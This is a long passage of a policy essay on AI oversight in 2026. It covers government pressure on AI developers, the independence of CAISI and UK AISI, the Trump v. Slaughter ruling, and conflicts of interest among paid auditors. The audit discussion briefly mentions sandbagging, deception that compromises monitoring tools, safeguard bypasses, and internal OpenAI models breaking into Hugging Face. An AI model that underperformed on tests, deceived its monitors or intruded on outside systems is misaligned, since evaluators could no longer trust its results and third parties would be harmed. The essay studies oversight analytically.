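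Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), which also reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power is well suited to cases where a developer tells customers that its safeguards work but its own tests suggest otherwise.

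Officials could use the investigation to obtain something unrelated to protecting consumers. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models. The company might therefore change a model to end the inquiry even if it had done nothing wrong. In *Vullo*, the regulator had found real violations and was accused of using them as leverage.

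So far this is a reason to watch the investigation, not evidence of abuse. Both companies had disclosed serious incidents that summer, which gave the FTC an obvious reason to ask questions. Revenge against Anthropic is a poor explanation for the whole inquiry, because the FTC is also investigating OpenAI, which had reached a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic was losing its own. Suspicion would be more justified if the FTC dropped its case against a company soon after the company gave the White House something it wanted.

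### What companies can threaten in return

Companies have leverage too, mainly because the government wants their models. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" even while threatening Anthropic. In April 2026, after Lin temporarily blocked the ban on the company, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on an earlier version of Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. Trump later told Axios that he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat, although the Pentagon was still defending the designation in court.

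This dependence protects the industry better than it protects any one company. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. In September, about six months after the designation, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. A developer's refusal is most powerful while its model can do something no rival's can, and such leads tend to be short in frontier AI.

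The government also depends on companies for expertise. Axios quotes Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that fewer than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan, more than five times its budget. With so few experts, officials may have to accept a company's word that a flaw is minor.

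But in June the lack of expertise seems to have hurt Anthropic. The government and the industry had no agreed scale for judging how serious a method of bypassing safeguards must be before anyone should intervene. A source told Axios that the government might have avoided export controls if such a scale had existed. Expertise gives a company leverage only when officials trust it, and otherwise they may assume the worst.

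Companies can also cite competition with China to argue against restrictions. While Mythos and Fable were switched off, American firms and allied governments lost tools they were using to defend their networks, and Chinese developers had a chance to win customers. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) raised the effect on American competitiveness within a week of the ban. But officials can cite China in favor of restrictions, because a model that helps Chinese intelligence break into American networks also harms the United States. Lutnick's letter relied on a rule about that danger. An appeal to competition with China therefore cannot show whether a restriction is wise without evidence about the particular model.

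A large company can also go to court with outside support. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case file for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, technology trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Smaller companies can rarely gather this much support. Madison River settled, and Brito describes a toy manufacturer that went out of business after threats from the Consumer Product Safety Commission. If AI start-ups face similar pressure, the public may never hear about it.

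### Is pressure justified in an emergency?

The best argument for informal pressure is that it is quick. In June, officials believed that people could use Fable to carry out serious attacks. The review procedure that Trump had ordered ten days earlier did not exist yet, and Congress had passed no general AI safety law. If the danger was as great as officials feared, a two-week interruption was a minor harm by comparison, and waiting months for a new rule would have been reckless. The technology was new, the facts were unclear, and both were changing fast, which is close to the conditions in which Wu defends threats.

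Still, the government made some choices that speed does not explain. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A short review by the agencies that test models might have shown whether the flaw was serious before Anthropic's customers lost access. The department could also have published its reasons along with the letter, which became public only because Bloomberg obtained it.

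The emergency argument is weak in the Pentagon dispute. The two sides had been negotiating since the autumn, the restrictions dated from the start of the contracts, and Hegseth allowed six months to phase Claude out. The D.C. Circuit still accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. Lin found no urgency that would justify skipping a hearing, and the six-month phase-out supports that finding.

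Unpredictable pressure may also make AI less safe. Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning behind the June letter could extend to any company whose cloud-based AI finds flaws in software. A developer that expects a sudden shutdown whenever someone gets around its safeguards has a reason to keep quiet about the next case or let fewer outsiders test its models. In the California lawsuit, 38 people who work in AI, though not neutral, argued that the Pentagon's actions would discourage experts like them from openly discussing the technology's dangers.

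The charge that the government rewards loyalty is harder to support. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump, and described OpenAI's new safeguards for military use as "safety theater". Amodei was not impartial, because he had just lost the Pentagon's business to a competitor. The Pentagon also needed another supplier, which is enough to explain why it turned to OpenAI.

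Even without favouritism, leverage is a poor substitute for safety rules because it pushes companies towards whatever the official in charge wants. In February the government punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions on Claude, and in June it shut down Fable because the safeguards were too weak. Each decision may have had a reasonable purpose, but a developer could not have avoided both by following a published standard. A later administration could also use the same powers to demand that a company release a model its own engineers consider unsafe.

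## Can a government testing body stay independent?

Even with a published safety standard, somebody would have to test developers' models against it and report the results honestly. A government testing body can do that only if it is independent of both the companies it tests and the politicians in office, and it can have one kind of independence without the other.

The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler criticised for keeping out new airlines, was well protected from politicians. Its members served six-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for specified reasons such as neglect of duty. This did not make the board independent of the established airlines. The Commerce Department had the opposite problem in June 2026, when it sent a letter shutting down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic clearly did not control the department, but the president could dismiss the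 official who signed the letter for any reason, and no other agency reviewed it first.

Suppose CAISI finds that a new model could help someone make a pathogen. The developer would probably prefer a milder report, and so might a president who has just praised the developer. A president who is feuding with the developer might prefer a harsher one. A ban on gifts from AI companies would not stop the president from pressuring CAISI. Even testers with secure government jobs might soften the report if they hope to work for the developer next year.

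CAISI and UK AISI also belong to departments that promote the AI industry. A presentation by NIST (2025) described CAISI as "industry's primary point of contact" within the US government. The United States once had a similar arrangement for nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

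The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. No statute established it, so a later administration could change it just as easily.

In February 2025 the Trump administration targeted the institute in its mass firing of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Probationary employees are mostly new hires, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that agencies can dismiss them much more easily than other federal staff. Because the institute was so new, most of its employees were on probation.

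The institute escaped at first, and Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) credits objections from Congress, the staff's technical expertise and general support from the technology industry. The industry's support helped protect the institute from politicians, but it may have made the institute less independent of industry, because a tester that partly owes its survival to the companies it tests has a reason not to offend them.

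The institute had an agreement to work with Elon Musk's company xAI while DOGE, the cost-cutting effort associated with Musk, was threatening it. An institute employee who found a serious flaw in an xAI model would have had to report it knowing that Musk might be able to eliminate their job. There is no public evidence that Musk used this power to influence a test, but a testing body should not have to rely on a company owner's restraint.

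In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Lutnick wanted CAISI to study "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). It would also look for harmful foreign influence in AI systems made by America's adversaries.

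The new mission still covers several of the worst dangers. Its weakness is that it is limited to "demonstrable" risks, when a testing body should also look for dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet. The new focus on adversaries gave CAISI something politically easy to publish. In September 2025 it released a very critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The findings may well have been right, but they suited both the administration and American developers, so we can learn little from them about CAISI's independence from either.

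### Directors who did not stay

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he lasted only a few days. A department official told Mitchell that the department had "decided to move in a different direction". MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that Burns lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed him out four days after he started.

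A rule against appointing a director who recently worked for a company that CAISI tests would be defensible, but it would have ruled Burns out before he started, and his time at OpenAI would have counted against him too. If the press reports are right, the White House objected specifically to his link to Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration over the Pentagon's demands. In that case, the White House made CAISI more independent of one developer but less independent of the president.

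Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but the department's April announcement, as Mitchell quotes it, had not mentioned this. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

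The post may now be harder to fill. A good candidate needs to understand frontier models, and most people who do have worked for a frontier developer. After what happened to Burns, such a candidate may wonder whether a past job at the wrong company would disqualify them.

### The order to stop publishing

After the White House had CAISI's May 2026 announcement of new testing agreements deleted, officials told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies, Gold reports. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put Trump's new executive order into effect, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, as relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

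The deletion is fairly easy to defend, since any White House would want to avoid an announcement that conflicts with an order the president is about to sign. A short pause in publishing could also be reasonable. But the government finished the August framework by 3 August, and CAISI had not resumed publishing three months later. In August, members of Congress began asking for an explanation.

The ban on meetings is harder to justify, because other agencies were about to design a review of frontier models and would have benefited from the advice of CAISI, the civilian office that had tested the most of them. According to the *Journal*, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Rivalry between departments may therefore explain CAISI's treatment better than a wish to hide particular results.

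There is little sign that AI companies wanted the silence. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the *Journal*'s report, and Gold found that much of the industry wanted CAISI to be the government's main contact for testing. On the known facts, this is political interference, not regulatory capture. There is no public evidence that anyone in the White House changed a test result, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a change because they can no longer see the results.

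The administration defends its approach by saying that many agencies have a part in AI policy. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called it a "whole-of-government effort", and officials told Gold that this suits a technology that affects so many industries. That is a good reason to involve the Treasury and the NSA, but not for CAISI to stop publishing. The need for flexibility is not a reason either, since a testing body can keep revising its methods and still publish what it finds.

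### Money and a move to the White House

CAISI has about 30 staff and a budget of less than $15 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Leading the Future, an election network that wants light AI regulation, launched with ten times that appropriation.

With a small budget, CAISI has to accept more of what developers tell it and depends on the goodwill of whoever decides next year's budget, which weakens its independence from both.

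In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. A law would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish CAISI, but would not by itself stop the White House from choosing its director or holding back its reports.

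Some officials would rather have the NSA do the testing. It has far more money and hacking expertise, so it would depend less on what companies tell it about cyberattacks. But the NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it has a use for the abilities that a safety tester is supposed to worry about. It is also among the most secretive government agencies, so the public would probably learn even less about the testing than it does now.

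Since August, CAISI has moved towards the White House instead. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. In November, two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, in which CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). By then CAISI had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

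A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. They may be right, since test results are of little use if the people making decisions never see them.

Critics fear that officials could now alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. The move gives more control over CAISI to Cairncross, who had helped stop its reports. The White House could get most of the benefit by having an adviser pass on CAISI's results while the testers stayed at NIST and published them. If the move is mainly about influence, we should expect CAISI to get a larger budget and start publishing again.

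### Britain's AI Security Institute

UK AISI has around 90 staff and a budget of roughly $80 million, about eight times the $10 million that Congress allocates to CAISI. Its legal position is not much stronger than CAISI's, because the British government set it up in 2023 within its science and technology department, without an act of Parliament.

British ministers changed the institute's mission before Lutnick changed CAISI's. In February 2025, days after a summit in Paris where Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not bias or free speech. The same announcement included a partnership with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services, so the department testing Anthropic's models was also seeking the company's help.

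Because UK AISI relies on developers' consent to test their models, a company that resents a harsh report can withhold its next model. Even a director whom ministers could not dismiss would therefore have a reason to avoid offending developers.

The institute has still published results that developers would not have chosen to release. In November 2024, it and the US institute jointly reported that they could routinely get around the safeguards they tested in a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic kept working with both institutes. This is decent evidence that a testing body can publish bad news without losing access, but the news was not very damaging, because researchers had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models. Earlier that year, UK AISI had reported that five models were highly vulnerable to simple attacks, without naming any of them.

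The joint report also shows that an American testing body could publish an unwelcome result about an American model in 2024. The two institutes later diverged more because of how politicians treated them than because of their legal status. British ministers also have less to lose from a harsh report, because most of the models come from American companies. Their restraint might not last if Britain had a leading developer, or if an American company threatened to cancel a large investment over a report.

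### Trump v. Slaughter

Legislatures can give an agency more protection by appointing its leaders for fixed terms, limiting the reasons for dismissing them, giving the agency its own source of money and requiring it to publish its work.

A fixed term gives an official little protection without a limit on dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. For many American agencies, Congress has let the president dismiss their leaders only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* in 1935.

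On 29 June 2026 the court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without relying on any of the permitted reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. In the majority's view, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, judging cases or suing companies.

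The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court upheld dismissal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

After *Slaughter*, the more power Congress gives an AI agency over companies, the less it can protect the agency's leaders from the president.

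| Type of US body | What it could do | Could Congress limit dismissal of its leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| AI commission modelled on the FTC | Make rules, fine developers and sue them | Almost certainly not |
| Commission that only tests models and publishes results | Inform the public and other agencies | Uncertain |
| Testing office whose head the commerce secretary appoints | The same, within a department | Uncertain |
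| Office that belongs to Congress | Report to Congress and the public | Yes, but it could not enforce rules |

A commission that only tests has a better claim to protection than one that issues licences. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power", according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). But his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, not research bodies. The claim would also weaken if developers were legally required to hand over their models, because the commission would be enforcing a law against private companies.

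The head of CAISI, in the third row of the table, may count as an "inferior officer", an official with limited authority who works under a superior. The court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of some inferior officers appointed by the head of a department. *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress can still do this, or whether the president may dismiss such officials directly.

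Congress could base an independent testing body on the Government Accountability Office, its auditor. The president cannot dismiss the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that this official may not exercise executive power, so a similar AI office could expose a dangerous model but could not fine its developer.

*Slaughter* concerns only the president's power. It does not stop New York or California from protecting the leaders of a state AI agency against being fired by their governors.

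### Protections that remain

The Congressional Research Service describes other ways for Congress to limit a president's control. Congress could require the Senate to approve an agency's leaders, require votes from both parties before a commission acts, or set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part.

These rules can backfire when the president can dismiss members at will. In January 2025 Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which left the board without a quorum and unable to decide cases. A president who disliked an AI testing commission could stop its work in the same way. Under a voluntary system, developers could then release their models without review.

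Independent funding has a similar weakness. It protects an agency from a hostile legislature, but a hostile director can still choose not to request the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. In 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the following quarter.

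A duty to publish looks more promising, because it does not depend on who runs the agency. Congress could require CAISI to release a summary of each evaluation within 60 days of a model's release, leaving out classified details and trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules about agency procedures, so such a duty would probably survive *Slaughter*.

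A government testing body can protect its independence by publishing results on dates fixed well in advance, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does with employment figures. On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported weak job growth, and Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The dismissal came too late to suppress the figures, and the bureau continued to publish. McEntarfer's successors may be more nervous about reporting bad news, but the public would at least notice if a scheduled report did not appear.

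For AI, the main risk of a duty to publish is that developers would refuse to hand over their models, which they can do as long as testing is voluntary.

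## Can auditors paid by AI companies be independent?

A president cannot dismiss a private auditor, so private audits avoid one of the main threats to CAISI. Their own problem is that the company being audited normally chooses and pays the auditor. The six AI companies that signed the September accord later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but neither the accord nor the deadline changes who chooses and pays them.

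Suppose an auditor earns a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer, expects to keep the contract for another five years, and finds that the developer's safeguards don't work. If an honest report carries a 50 percent chance of losing the client, its expected cost is $500,000. If a false report has a 2 percent chance of causing a scandal that costs the auditor $5 million, its expected cost is only $100,000. The auditor could also protect the contract without lying, by agreeing to leave the weakest safeguard out of the audit or by describing the failure as an area for improvement.

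### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which tested a way to remove it at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired a certified firm, whose staff were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollution in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The system had decent safeguards on paper, since no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

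In practice, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the measurements for a typical plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing their readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 randomly chosen plants and left it unchanged for another 240. From 2009, each plant in the reformed group had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover real measurements. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

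The colleges also repeated some readings at plants outside the reform, which showed how badly the old system worked. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with only 19 percent of the colleges' readings. If the auditors' readings had clustered there because regulatory capture led officials to set the limit slightly above what plants already emitted, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

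Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this share by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were much more willing to report violations at the plants in the reform, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

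Pollution also fell, and about six months after the last audits it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on honesty, because the reduction was mostly in water pollution and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if a few extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Those plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where pollution was less than 50 percent over the limit.

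Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests this change helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have colluded with the auditors they were checking.

### What carries over to AI

Competent auditors filed false reports when the plant they were auditing could replace them, and mostly stopped when it couldn't. The same problem could probably arise with AI auditors, because nothing about it is specific to industrial pollution. The old system's rules on qualifications and rotation did not prevent false reports, so similar rules for AI auditors may not be enough.

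The repeat checks are harder to copy for AI. A college could take a sample from the same pipe ten days later and compare it with a legal limit. A second team can similarly check some facts about AI, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described, whether its safeguards were on, and whether the model it sells is the one the auditor examined. But nobody can repeat a measurement of the chance that a model will help cause a disaster next year. If two auditors disagree about that, a regulator can't easily tell whether one of them is dishonest, mistaken or just more worried. Paying auditors for accuracy might then reward them for guessing what the second team will say.

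Even simple tests of AI systems are less stable than pollution readings. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that the same input can produce different outputs by chance, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Repeat checks would require the developer to preserve the exact version the auditor tested.

Plants in Gujarat also knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day. AI audits face a similar problem called sandbagging, in which the model itself deliberately performs worse on a test than it could. A second team might repeat the test correctly and get the same misleading result.

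Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a plant, and pollution fell mainly where the regulator was likely to use that power. A developer with a bad audit under the September accord faces no such regulator, so more honest audits might change its behaviour much less than they changed the plants'.

### Boeing and the accountants

Aircraft certification is a precedent for using checkers who work for the company itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. At Boeing, these employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

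Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House transportation committee investigation found that several Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA had known about an alarming 2012 simulator test, in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, but none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents with this delegated authority reported feeling undue pressure.

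Delegation was not the only cause. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and the agency's own staff might have missed the danger even if they had done all the work. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees, and flying had become very safe under the existing system. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform, but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and created penalties for managers who interfere with them. The September accord's internal safety teams have no comparable protection.

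Financial auditing is a closer parallel, since the auditors are outsiders whom the company pays. American accountants largely policed themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Andersen therefore risked losing $52 million a year if it challenged Enron's accounts.

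In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine or ban them. The same law stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave a committee of independent directors the power to hire and dismiss the auditor. Companies still pay for their own audits and can keep the same firm for decades. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported making companies change auditors regularly.

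The reform's effect is hard to measure because it covered every listed American company at once. The most useful comparison is between foreign auditors, because some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors open to inspection were more likely than the others to warn that a client might fail or that its financial controls were weak. This suggests that inspecting auditors helps even when the client still pays them.

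But inspection has not solved the problem. The board found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023, although it deliberately picks many risky ones. Inspectors can also be compromised. Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, with help from people who had moved from the board to KPMG or hoped to. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

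### Four levels of AI audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for AI audits. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate models and would benefit if demand for audits grew. But the paper also openly describes what a cheap audit can miss, which promotional material would normally leave out.

It describes four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust.

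| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Remote access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal safety documents, staff interviews, samples of training logs, and the ability to remove all safeguards | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
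| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools themselves | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Short-notice inspections, checks on the hardware, and several independent audit teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that only level 1 was achievable. They expected level 2 to become possible by mid-2026 and the higher levels in 2027 at the earliest. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

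A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor could repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether the company followed its own release procedure. Only the level 2 auditor has much chance of catching a company that published its good results and left out the bad ones.

Under the plan, auditors would also examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. An accurate audit of OpenAI's public products in early July 2026 could still have missed the models in internal testing that broke into Hugging Face.

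### Rules on conflicts of interest

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and that other team members disclose theirs. Audit firms should not sell consulting to the same client or accept fees that depend on the audit's result. People who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, should wait before working on an audit involving their former employer.

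They concede that this last rule is not enough, because an auditor may still expect a harsh report to cost it the next contract. Other professions try to limit this risk by treating a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. Frontier AI has too few companies for that to work easily. Even if all six of the accord's signatories paid the same, each would provide about 17 percent of the income of a specialist firm that audited all of them and had no other clients. The plan suggests a higher limit, or auditors with other lines of business.

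The small number of experts creates a similar difficulty. Perhaps a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models when the plan came out, and many experts in the field hold shares in AI companies. Former employees may be unable to sell their shares quickly if the company is not yet public. Excluding all shareholders could leave too few competent auditors, but someone whose savings depend on a developer might then help decide whether its model is dangerous if they are included. The plan suggests limiting shareholders to narrow technical work under a lead auditor who holds no shares, which is a reasonable compromise while the field is so small.

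Some evaluators have adopted common rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, RAND, Transluce and other evaluation groups founded in December 2025, has a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, a member that tests models for biological risks, says it applies the standard by asking for versions of a model without safety filters, choosing its own methods, and stating publicly if it had too little access. It says it accepts money from some companies to cover its costs, but discloses this and refuses any funding that depends on the results.

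A developer sees SecureBio's report before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information. The developer cannot have a result removed just because it is unfavourable. SecureBio must tell readers if any deletions materially affect its conclusions.

These are good rules, but SecureBio's account of its own practices can't show how well they work in a dispute. AEF-1 also deals with the financial conflict mainly through disclosure. Readers who know that a company paid for a report can be more sceptical of it, but disclosure doesn't change the evaluator's incentive to win another contract.

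### How the accord compares

The accord's auditing commitment is much weaker than these standards. It does not set a level of assurance or specify what the auditor may see. The table compares its terms with those of the Gujarat reform and American financial auditing.

| | Gujarat reform | US financial audits since 2002 | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers, at random | A committee of independent directors | The company |
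| Who pays? | A central pool | The company | The company |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | Engineering colleges | The PCAOB | Nobody |
| Who can act on a bad result? | The pollution regulator | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | The company's board |

The accord requires an independent board committee to receive the auditor's findings, which gives some protection against managers who would like to suppress a report. But the accord doesn't give the committee the power to hire or dismiss the auditor, which American law does give it for financial audits. Directors also have a duty to shareholders, who may want a model released early.

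Desai similarly criticises the accord for not specifying who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts. One developer could hire a team for a six-month investigation, another could commission a narrow review from the firm that helped design its controls, and both would have kept the promise. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells such audits and would probably gain business from the proposed remedies, which include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her criticism is still correct, and anyone can check it against the accord's one page of text. Her interest is more a reason to be cautious about the remedies, since strict qualifications could favour established assurance firms over small non-profits that know more about frontier models.

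A signatory could still do much better than the accord requires. If a company publishes its auditor's name, the scope of the work, the access it gave and any financial ties, outsiders can judge the audit against the four levels.

### How companies limit outside evaluators

An AI company can keep considerable control over an evaluation without owning or bribing the evaluator. Developers usually negotiate a separate confidential contract for each evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the evaluation's timing, scope and publication. Sometimes the public does not learn who the evaluator was.

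Access is probably the most important of these controls. An evaluator with five days to test a model may honestly report that it found no serious danger, when five weeks would have revealed one. Like UK AISI, it may also lose access to the next model if it complains publicly, so even an evaluator that takes no money from developers can depend on them.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, would leave developers largely in control of outside assessments. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes these assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims and add expertise "where appropriate", and the developer presumably decides when that is.

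Companies have good reason to review reports before publication, because a careless one could reveal how to make a weapon or bypass a safeguard. But a company could also describe an embarrassing result as a sensitive one. In one case, METR reduced this risk by reading the full version of a company's safety document and then saying publicly whether the deletions in the published version were reasonable. Readers still had to trust METR's judgment, but didn't have to rely only on the company's.

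Outside evaluators can publish unwelcome findings despite these limits. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. SecureBio has also published its own reports on OpenAI models. In both cases, OpenAI had to agree to cooperate.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on the company's employees, who know which logs to ask for and which official explanations to doubt. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can talk.

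On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details of what the three had done.

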